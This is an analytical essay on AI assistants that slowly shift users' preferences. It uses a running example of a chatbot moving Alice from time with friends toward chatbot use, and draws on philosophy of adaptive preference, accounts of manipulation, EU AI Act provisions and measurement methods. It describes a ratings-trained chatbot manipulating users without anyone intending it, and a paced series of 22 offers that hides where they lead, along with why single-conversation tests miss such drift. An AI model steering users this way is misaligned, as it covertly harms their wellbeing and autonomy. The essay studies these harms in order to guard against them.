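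The 153 least stable participants kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. Some of this was probably inattention, but they may also have judged each case on its own merits without trying to follow a rule. Participants who took longer over the repeated pairs tended to be slightly less consistent, which inattention alone wouldn't explain.

An optimizer would add a third possibility. Suppose a hospital's software always displayed life expectancy first, and its users gradually began to base their decisions on life expectancy alone. The rules fitted to their decisions would get simpler, as the stable group's did, but the screen layout would have caused the change.

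Better study designs can help distinguish noise, learning and distortion. People's values seldom change within minutes, so researchers can estimate noise by asking someone about the same pair twice in one session and checking whether the answers differ. To test for learning, they could give people who have never used the software the same facts that its users have seen. If these people's answers moved in the same direction as the users' answers, information could explain the shift. To test for distortion, researchers could shuffle the order of the features and see whether users still followed their new rule. Keswani and colleagues also want to ask people for their reasons, which choices alone don't reveal. Reasons would help, though a persuasive system may have supplied them.

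Developers need to know why a person's answers have changed before they choose a remedy. Some training methods give more weight to the person's latest choices, which makes sense if the person has been learning. Others are designed to tolerate noisy answers. If the system caused the change, giving recent choices more weight would train it on the results of its own influence.

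## Whether later approval shows that a change was good

Suppose a developer has established that the assistant changed Alice's preferences. When she spent 4 hours a week with friends and 1 with a chatbot (A), she would have refused to switch to 1 hour with friends and 4.41 with the chatbot (B). Now that she is at B, she is glad she switched. The developer cannot determine which of these judgments to trust by measuring how much her preferences shifted.

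The main reason to trust the later verdict is that Alice now knows what B is like. At A she could only imagine it, and people often imagine unfamiliar lives badly. Always deferring to the earlier self would also block good changes. A boy who hates reading could veto his own schooling, and people who grew up accepting slavery could have vetoed its abolition. In both cases, the change improves the judgment of the people who would have blocked it.

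Later approval is also an established standard in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that they consider a nudge legitimate if the person would approve of it afterward, given time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no errors in reasoning. They call this the "as judged by themselves" test. It excludes approval that rests on ignorance or confusion, but Alice at B may be neither ignorant nor confused.

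Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, gives another reason to discount the earlier verdict. He holds that what is prudent for you doesn't depend on how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. On that view, the fact that Alice would have disliked the idea of B if she had stayed at A doesn't count against B.

### Sour grapes

In a fable by La Fontaine, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes decides they aren't worth having. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) uses the fox to ask why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement. The fox seems to lose nothing if somebody keeps him away from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. Philosophers call preferences like the fox's adaptive.

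The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a similar worry about people who are content with severe deprivation. Sen cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which widowers were far more likely than widows to report poor health, although widows were especially deprived. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the broader problem as people reporting more well-being than their circumstances warrant. This can happen without the fox's self-deception, since someone may never have wanted what she lacks. Sen and Nussbaum therefore judge how people are doing partly by what they can do and be, such as eating adequately or taking part in public life.

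Elster objects to only some of the preferences that fit a person's circumstances. In a 1982 essay, he contrasts adaptation that happens "behind my back" with deliberate character planning, in which someone trains herself to want what she can get, as the Stoics recommended. He thinks wants formed through character planning can be autonomous, meaning that they are the person's own.

It is hard to say exactly where the line falls. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, proposes that the problem is covert influence, where the real explanation of a preference would stop being the explanation if the person knew it. A fox who thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't reach them couldn't keep thinking so if he knew that was his only reason. Colburn points out that the line can't simply separate conscious from unconscious processes, because people rarely decide to become hungry,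 and hunger doesn't threaten their autonomy. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, draws the line at coherence instead, arguing that character planning leaves a person's preferences consistent with one another and sour grapes doesn't. But Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, argues that deliberate planning can also go wrong, because people can compromise their own autonomy when they intentionally resign themselves to oppression.

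Elster also gives a reason to distrust earlier contentment. He imagines that the Industrial Revolution raised people's wants faster than their ability to satisfy them. They were less satisfied than before, but they wouldn't have gone back. Someone who only adds up satisfaction would have to call this a loss. Elster thinks it could still be a gain, because people had stopped limiting their wants to what a village could offer. If he is right, a system that always prevents satisfaction from falling may keep people resigned to too little.

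### In defense of adapted preferences

Some philosophers think the critics of adaptive preferences reject too many of them. A runner whose knees give out may come to love swimming, and it would be odd to tell her that this love doesn't count because she can no longer run. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own reflective appraisal distinguishes them from the fox's sour grapes. A difficulty for this view is deciding what kind of reflection should count, because people can endorse muddled preferences on reflection, but requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding.

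Serene Khader, who writes about women's empowerment, warns against assuming that deprived people have no real will of their own. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may value her own health and still be making the best bargain open to her. Khader is concerned only with preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, that were formed in bad conditions, and that people would probably give up in better ones.

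These two defenses can lead to different conclusions about Alice. If she reflects on her life at B and still endorses it, Bruckner's standard gives no reason to overrule her. Khader's standard also requires judging whether one hour a week with friends is enough for a person to flourish. Alice's approval can't settle that question, so anyone who answers it needs a view of which goods matter, something von Weizsäcker hoped economists could avoid.

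Alice's preference for B also isn't a case of sour grapes, in which losing an option distorts a preference, if she could always easily go back to A and knew it. Elster says that a want can't be the product of necessity if the person is free to do otherwise and knows she is, though he adds that other disreputable mechanisms might still have shaped it.

### Being glad of a worse choice

Someone can also be glad of a bad choice without any distortion. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where predicting that you'll be glad is a good way to decide. She is choosing whether to work on a paper or see a movie, knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work. Then she describes a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait, but this seems a poor reason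 to have a baby at fourteen.

Harman identifies a principle that would make both arguments good. Roughly, if you can predict that you will reasonably prefer something later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse a judge, you should prefer it now. The corresponding principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, so a well-informed later self is like an expert. But coming to love someone can change what it is reasonable to prefer, even without new information. The young mother can reasonably be glad that her child exists because she loves the child, while recognizing that her life would have gone better if she had waited. Before she conceives, she has no such reason because there is no child for her to love.

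Harman makes the same argument about parents who could restore a deaf baby's hearing. If they decline, they may later love the deaf adult their child has become and reasonably not wish for someone different. Harman argues that this doesn't show they were right to decline. She also thinks being deaf is worse than being able to hear. She acknowledges that this claim is controversial, but her objection to inferring the right choice from later gladness doesn't depend on it.

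Later gladness is still some evidence in most cases. Harman would be glad of having worked on her paper because working was the better choice, so the gladness points to a real advantage. She lists conditions that undermine such evidence:

- The gladness would be unreasonable, as when a drug makes someone pleased with choices that ruin her.
- It would rest on misleading evidence.
- It would come from love for a particular person.
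- It would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

The last condition fits Alice well. If she is glad of B because she can't imagine herself as someone who needs four hours a week with friends, her gladness shows much more about who she is now than about whether the move was good for her.

A simpler problem is that a person might have approved of either outcome, in which case her approval can't show that one was better. The fourteen-year-old would be glad of either choice, because if she waits, she will love the child she has later. Alice would likewise prefer A if she had stayed there, and C, with far more time with friends, if another company had led her there.

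Comparing how strongly people would approve of each outcome doesn't solve this. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, but she would love it so much that she couldn't bear the thought of its not existing. If she doesn't have it, she will be only mildly glad of her prudence, so she would be gladder after making the worse choice.

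### Transformative experience and the weighting of selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can make some of these choices rationally. She calls an experience transformative when people can't know what it is like without having it and it changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. People facing such a choice can't fully imagine the new life, so it is hard to evaluate in advance, and it is unclear whether they should judge it by their current values or the ones they will acquire.

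Harman (2015) replies in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that someone who can't imagine parenthood can still choose rationally by relying on what parents tell her. But parents may mistake their gladness that their children exist for evidence that having them was the better choice. Anyone at A who asks people at B for advice faces the same problem.

Richard Pettigrew thinks a person should choose on behalf of all her selves, past, present and future. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he compares this to choosing for a group whose members want different things. The person takes a weighted average of the values her selves assign to the outcome. She should normally give every self some weight, but she may give more to her present self, and none to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent.

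In his paper on nudging, Pettigrew works through two cases with invented numbers. In both, he gives the present self a weight of ¾ and the future self a weight of ¼.

| | Value of parenthood now | Value of parenthood once a parent | Weighted value of parenthood | Weighted value of staying child-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | 8 | 128 | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy Parent | 128 | 12 | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 | 120 |

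The child-free figures need no averaging, because people who stay child-free keep their values. In the first case, the person now prefers being child-free, 12 to 8, but the weighting favors adopting. In the second, she wants a child beforehand, and afterward she still rates her life above the child-free alternative, which by then she values at only 8. Her approval before and after doesn't show how much less she has come to value her life. The weighting includes that large fall, so it favors staying child-free.

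Pettigrew replaces Thaler and Sunstein's test with one that uses these weighted values. Under this test, a nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted values favor it both before and after the nudge, using the weights she gives her selves at each time. In Happy Parent, a government could legitimately nudge someone toward a life she currently doesn't want.

This is worrying when whoever does the nudging can also influence how much the later self values the result. With the weights in the table, the method favors the new life if the later self values it above 24. If the person gives that self only 1 percent of the weight, the threshold rises to 408, but a strong enough attachment would still exceed it. Harman's example of Mary shows how love can make someone value an outcome that highly even when everyone is worse off. Pettigrew asks only what would be good for the parent, so he could set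 aside the harm to Mary's other children, but Mary would be worse off too. The method also needs a common scale for different selves, as adding up Bob's scores did.

### Testing Alice's approval

The later self's approval alone rules out few changes. In von Weizsäcker's model, once Alice is used to 1 hour with friends and 2 with the chatbot, she prefers that to A, although it gives her three fewer hours with friends and only one more with the chatbot. No series of steps she would accept leads there from A, but if an assistant put her there without asking and waited for her to adapt, she would approve. With only 1.5 hours of chatbot time instead of 2, however, she would want to go back to A even after adapting completely.

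#### Approval by both selves

Requiring Alice's approval before a change as well as after it protects her only if somebody applies the test to the whole change from A to B, which requires a record of where she started. Moving her directly to B fails the test because she would refuse at A. But if she moves in 22 small steps, she approves of each one both before and after it.

Elster suggests a related condition, that people shouldn't reverse a strict preference when their options change. They may become indifferent between things they used to rank, or start to rank things they used to treat alike. He imagines someone who, while free, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he would rather be a guard than a prisoner, or even than a free civilian. Alice's preferences between A and B have also reversed, so her case fails the condition.

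A complete loss of interest would still meet this condition. If the assistant had left Alice indifferent to seeing her friends, her preference would not have reversed. The condition also counts against cases where someone simply learns to love something they once disliked. Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later self has the same problem, since it lets the boy who hates reading veto his schooling.

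#### Approval after learning how the change came about

The developer could instead show Alice how the assistant led her to B. John Christman proposed in 1991 that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on its history. Roughly, a desire is Alice's own only if she didn't resist the way it developed when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of both self-deception and influences that inhibit it.

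Merely asking Alice afterward whether she approves is a much weaker test. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a reluctant citizen adopt a child. When he later learns what it did, he is grateful, because he loves the child. Alice could similarly read a log of all 22 offers, see that the assistant had planned the destination, and thank it for its patience. Asking whether she wants her old preferences back may not help either, because, as Pettigrew notes, people's preferences about their preferences often change along with the rest.

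Christman's condition would be harder to satisfy if it were applied to Alice at A and she could see the whole plan, because she might well resist. If each successive Alice examines only the step in front of her, none of them resists. Christman's wording allows both readings, and a developer who wanted a favorable answer could choose the second.

Disclosure is still useful when approval depends on something hidden. If Alice learned that her diet assistant had soothed a justified worry, she might well withdraw her approval. Colburn gives the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Once audience members learn why they want ice cream, they have to find another reason for wanting it or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving.

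#### Approval that survives exposure to alternatives

Alice could also go back to A for a while and then choose. This is a good way to detect forgetting. It would also expose the fox, who would presumably change his mind about the grapes if he were given some.

But a long trial also changes the preferences of the person judging. In the model, Alice comes to prefer A once her habits have moved a little more than halfway back toward it, measured in logarithms. If each week at A closes a fifth of the remaining gap, she still prefers B after three weeks but prefers A after four. If she then returns to B for long enough, she will prefer B again. Whoever sets the length of the trial therefore decides its result. A preference that stayed the same through long stays in both places would be much better evidence. Someone who adapts completely, as Alice does, would fail that stricter test.

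The test would be hard to run on someone who has become a parent or changed religion, because they may be unable to return to their earlier life. It might be practical in other cases. For example, a user could spend two months with a chatbot and two without, switching more than once, and the developer could record her choice at the end of each period.

#### A legitimate process

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, asks whether a change in values came about legitimately, rather than whether the new values are better. In one of her examples, a man who finds jazz boring suspects he is missing something, keeps going to concerts and comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz because she belongs to a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Both end up with the same taste, but Ammann thinks only the man's change is legitimate. To judge legitimacy, she looks at how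 far people determined the process themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

Ammann's third example is closer to Alice's. A recommender system shows someone many videos about jazz until he becomes obsessed with it. Nobody coerced him, but he didn't set out to like jazz, and the company's interest in his attention shaped what he saw. She considers this case ambiguous.

Alice could refuse every offer, so formally she could always have stopped. But a thorough enough shift in her preferences can leave her free to refuse while removing any wish to. The developer can still learn something from questions whose answers don't depend on whether Alice is now pleased: who chose where her preferences would end up, whether she knew this when she accepted the first step, and whether the assistant made going back as easy as going on.

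This standard has drawbacks. An objector compares some worthwhile changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepts that her standard would sometimes forbid changes that would have been good from several points of view, including pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but she thinks abandoning it would risk much worse outcomes.

Pettigrew similarly objects to governments nudging people toward a life they will later endorse when those people haven't yet decided how much weight to give their future selves. He makes an exception if there is strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that favor that life. Their later endorsement may satisfy many accounts of autonomy, but governments, and perhaps other actors with great power over people's lives, shouldn't be free to shape what citizens want.

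*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards tied to their role, such as what a good assistant would do, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. A rule that an assistant must disclose where its suggestions are leading would have given Alice at A a chance to refuse. The negotiators' own preferences can drift too, so it would be safer for them to write the rules before the assistant has had years to change what they consider normal.

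## Whether moving people's standards is manipulation

Alice might not have accepted the first of her assistant's 22 offers if it had told her where they were leading. The assistant could have manipulated her even if the move was good for her. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, imagine a manipulator who subtly gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man is healthier, but he no longer understands why he lives as he does. They count that loss of understanding as a harm that a greater benefit could outweigh.

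Four versions of Alice's story help to compare accounts of manipulation. In each, she goes from A (4 hours a week with friends and 1 with the chatbot) to B (1 hour with friends and 4.41 with the chatbot), and is glad about the change.

- **By-product.** The developers make the chatbot faster. Alice uses it more, gets used to seeing her friends less, and comes to prefer B. Nobody foresaw this, and nothing in the chatbot's training rewarded it.
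- **Trained.** The developers train the chatbot on users' ratings. Moving people toward B happens to raise the ratings, so training favors it, though nobody intends or notices this.
- **Paced.** A designer wants Alice at B and knows she would refuse to go there directly, so he splits the change into 22 offers. He describes each one truthfully and lets her refuse, but never mentions the next.
- **Disclosed.** The designer makes the same offers at the same pace. But first he shows Alice the destination and explains that she would refuse it today and will probably prefer it later, and she agrees to the plan.

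### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Pressure includes nagging and emotional blackmail, which make it unpleasant to refuse. Alice faces no such pressure because she can turn down any offer without penalty.

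The idea that manipulation bypasses reason can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, manipulation produces behavior without any input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Alice thinks about how to spend her evenings, so none of the four versions qualifies as manipulation. Guilt trips don't qualify either, which suggests that this reading is too narrow. On the loose reading, manipulation brings non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. Being used to something is not in itself a reason to want it, so all four versions qualify, even the one Alice agreed to. Dressing up for a job interview also qualifies, so this reading seems too broad.

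Robert Noggle proposed a trickery account in 1996, arguing that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it is focused on something less relevant to the choice. The ideals are the manipulator's own, so someone who passes on a falsehood he believes is not manipulating. In the paced version, Alice has no false belief about any offer, but the designer keeps her attention on one small step. If he recognizes that the destination matters more to her decision, he is tricking her in Noggle's sense.

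Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, by which they mean intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. She must be unaware of the influence and unable to discover it easily if she tried to understand her own decision. They think this explains why people feel played when they learn they've been manipulated.

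In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) focuses instead on the manipulator's indifference. He defines manipulation as purposeful influence whose means are not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the target. Nobody has to intend the purpose. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers were thinking, and a recommender can have the function of holding attention. The chatbot in the trained version has the function of winning approval, and training selected its methods because they achieved this.

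In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues against the trickery account with the case of a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment. She doesn't care about the environment and uses the arguments only because they win votes. The voters reason well and reach a sound conclusion, so she hasn't tried to make their beliefs fall short of any ideal. Klenk still considers her a manipulator because she would have used bad arguments if those had worked better.

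### Four features and the difficulty of measuring them

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that definitions of AI manipulation can draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of the system's actions, the user's state and the reward, then checking whether a path from the actions to the reward runs through the user. In the trained version, the chatbot's replies affect Alice's preferences, and her preferences affect her ratings. Diagrams of real systems are harder to draw, partly because preferences and beliefs aren't clearly separate. Manipulation also doesn't have to come from the reward, since a language model can learn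 it by imitating novels and internet text.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior serves an objective. They want to distinguish systematic behavior from accidents, and make no claim about whether the system has a mind. One possible test is to change how users respond and see whether the system adjusts to keep its influence. For example, if Alice adapted more slowly, leading her to B would take more and smaller steps. A chatbot that switched to smaller steps would appear to be planning around her tolerance, but so would a chatbot that simply made a smaller offer each time she refused.

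Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Asking her is an unreliable way to measure it, because she may misunderstand the system or agree too readily that it influenced her. The system's developers may not understand its strategy either. It's also unclear what she would need to know for the influence not to be covert: that a system is operating, how it chooses its replies, or how the developers trained it.

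To measure harm, researchers need to compare Alice's life with the life she would otherwise have had and decide which is better. They can't rely on her preferences for this, because those preferences reverse between A and B. For political opinions, researchers would have to decide which shifts count as damage.

### How the accounts judge the four versions

None of these papers discusses Alice, so the verdicts in the table come from applying their definitions to her case. The table leaves out harm, which is open to dispute in every version.

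| Account | By-product | Trained | Paced | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason (strict) | No | No | No | No |
| Bypasses reason (loose) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle) | No | No | Yes, if he knows he is diverting her attention | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | No, since nobody intends it | Yes | No |
| Indifference (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on why he discloses |
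| Features present (Carroll, Chan and colleagues) | Covertness | Incentive, covertness, perhaps intent | Incentive, intent, covertness | Incentive and intent, but she assents |

The two readings of bypassing reason treat all four versions alike. The other accounts largely agree that the designer who hides his plan is manipulating Alice and that the unforeseen by-product is not manipulation. They disagree most about the trained version.

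### A shift that nobody intended

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts and keeps the ones that increase engagement. The algorithm could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent can say the algorithm's influence only resembles manipulation. Others drop the intent requirement, or blame the designer for not taking enough care.

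Some philosophers don't require full intent even when the manipulator is a person. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem like a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

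Baron's standard gives a sensible answer for developers. A team that trains on ratings without knowing that this can shift preferences hasn't been reckless. A team that knows about the risk and doesn't check for it arguably has been, and one that measures the shift and releases the chatbot anyway has accepted the shift. Alice's preferences shift by the same amount in all three cases, so intent matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether she needs protection.

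Carroll, Chan and colleagues worry that defining manipulation without requiring intent would include too much. A system might do something covert and harmful once while trying out actions at random, and it would seem odd to call that manipulation. But this worry is about isolated accidents. If training has shaped a chatbot to move thousands of users the same way, its behavior isn't accidental, even if nobody planned it.

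### Honest steps toward a hidden destination

The designer in the paced version can point out in his defense that he told no lies. Alice understood each offer and was free to refuse it. If each of the 22 offers was acceptable on its own, it's hard to see how the series could be manipulation.

But true statements can mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane and tells her about real recent crashes. Similarly, when the designer offers Alice one small change and says nothing else, he suggests that only a small change is at stake.

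Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, thinks it is enough for manipulation that someone changes a person's behavior through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain." The designer split up the move because he expected Alice to refuse B if she saw it coming. If he was right, his plan worked only because she was unaware of it.

But he might have been wrong. In the 22-step calculation, Alice uses her present preferences to compare each offer only with what she has now. If she chose that way, she would accept every offer even if she knew the whole plan. Strudler's test would then give no reason to call the plan manipulation, although the designer would still be exploiting her short-sightedness.

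Susser and colleagues also require that manipulation exploit a weakness, and their examples are mostly biases such as anchoring. Getting used to things is normally useful, since it helps people live with illness and loss, but it becomes a weakness when somebody else can measure how fast a person adapts and set the pace of change to match.

### When the plan is open

On most of the accounts, a designer who discloses his plan and gets Alice's agreement is not manipulating her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues hold that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded. For example, a smoker who can't stop all at once might ask an app to cut her allowance by one cigarette a week, because she expects to get used to each cut.

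But influence can be open and still be manipulative if the target hasn't agreed to it. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, cites a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin in which a man competes with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. He drinks in front of her, offers her alcohol and openly wants her to relapse. During a stressful time she does, and she loses the promotion. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation, strictly speaking, succeeds only if the target is unaware of it, so they would have to say that he failed to manipulate her, which is hard to believe. Carroll, Chan and colleagues classify influence as coercion if the target knows about it but doesn't assent to it. That doesn't fit this case either, because nobody forced her to drink.

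Klenk's account raises a further doubt about disclosure. A company might tell Alice the whole plan only because its tests showed that openness increases sign-ups. On Klenk's view, the company would then be manipulating her, like the politician with her good arguments, even if everything it told her was true. This seems too strict as a rule for companies, which do most things because they work. But it suggests that an auditor could ask whether the company would have kept quiet if that had brought in more sign-ups.

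Alice's awareness of the plan may also fade. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing technologies they use often. If she agrees to the plan in January and nobody mentions it again, by June it may influence her without her noticing, just as a hidden plan would. Reminders would help, though by then she would be judging the plan with preferences it had already changed.

### The objection that everything shapes preferences

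A critic can object that this condemns too much, since teachers, friends, advertisers and shop layouts all change what people want. Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Some defenders of nudges go further and argue that because a doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, choosing the order deliberately can't be manipulative.

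The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes, so that the rival is late for his interview. Similarly, any change a designer makes to a chatbot will have some size, but it doesn't have to be the largest change that Alice won't refuse.

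Teaching is a harder case because a system that orders math exercises to help pupils learn has an incentive to change what they believe, and must do so to be useful. Carroll, Chan and colleagues take this as a reason not to count all intentional influence as manipulation, and note that people can consent to being taught. On Klenk's account, teaching also differs from manipulation because a good teacher chooses explanations that let pupils see the reasons for themselves. He thinks parents often manipulate small children, and that this becomes less acceptable as the children get better at responding to reasons.

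Some philosophers accept the broad use of "manipulation" but deny that the word implies wrongdoing. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is common and often valuable, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly as manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous.

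Calling the designer a manipulator therefore doesn't settle whether he acted wrongly. But Alice can object to what he did without using that word or claiming that she lost her autonomy. He hid the destination from her because he knew she would want to know about it.

The objection also treats large and small influences alike. Kanwal and Tran argue that the demands on a system should grow with its influence, so one that stays with people for years and adapts to each of them needs stronger guarantees than one with slight, passing effects. Unlike a poster, an assistant that Alice talks to every day can observe how quickly she gets used to it.

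### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright. Its Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025 and covers a system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
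- It leads someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but an effect alone can meet the second condition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposes looking for intent in the system's own planning, which would exclude systems that manipulate only incidentally. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could also come from the designers, the product's purpose, or effects that somebody should have foreseen, as in negligence law. Under that last approach, the ban could cover the trained version of Alice's story if her developers should have known what training on ratings can do.

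The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are a non-binding interpretation of the bans. One of their examples, which Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026) describes, is a game that monitors children and gives them personalized rewards in addictive loops. The harm can include addiction and poor results at school, and it may last into adulthood. The example falls under a related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, but it shows that harm can count even if it builds up gradually. Recital 29 of the Act, which explains both bans, also mentions harm that accumulates over time.

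Alice's case would be harder to prove. Other people can recognize the damage to an addicted child, but Alice is a healthy adult who says she is happy. A regulator would have to argue that losing three hours a week with friends is significant harm, against her own testimony. The designer could add that nothing impaired her ability to make an informed decision, since she knew all about each offer. That defense works only if the law treats the 22 decisions separately.

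Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. National authorities handle most other systems. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for the newest Article 5 bans at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to manipulation. The Commission has also opened a complaint tool (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*), but people who have come to like what a system did to them are unlikely to use it.

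Since August, chatbots have also had to identify themselves as automated. Alice would then know that she is talking to a chatbot, but not where its suggestions are leading her.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on December 2, 2026. They don't concern slow changes in preferences, but they deal with unintended results more clearly than the ban on manipulation does. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can break them without intending to produce such material, if the output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for manipulation would remove the need to argue about what "purposefully"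 means for a chatbot trained on ratings.

### Whether tests would catch a slow change

The Commission says that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address harmful manipulation as a large-scale risk, alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. To address manipulation, providers have to measure it. A test that covers only single conversations, as the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations did, will probably miss a gradual shift in people's standards.

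Suppose each daily conversation with a chatbot moves users' preferences by 0.01 standard deviations (an invented figure), and these shifts add up. Researchers would need about 157,000 people using the chatbot, and as many in a comparison group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of one conversation. After 100 days the shift would be a full standard deviation, and about 17 people in each group would be enough. A company that wants to release a model next month may not be willing to wait that long, but the 28-day experiment run with OpenAI shows that tests lasting weeks are feasible.

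Developers could also keep monitoring their systems after release. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that subtle influence over long periods may go undetected without dedicated monitoring. They also note that companies have little reason to look for it, since proof of manipulation would damage them, and that outside researchers rarely get the access they would need.

One easy step they suggest is for a platform to ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. The platform would also have to keep the first answer. If Alice accepts one offer a month and her answers follow her habits, a platform that compares each answer only with the previous one will see the time she wants with friends fall by about 6 percent each month, although the total fall from her first answer will be 75 percent.
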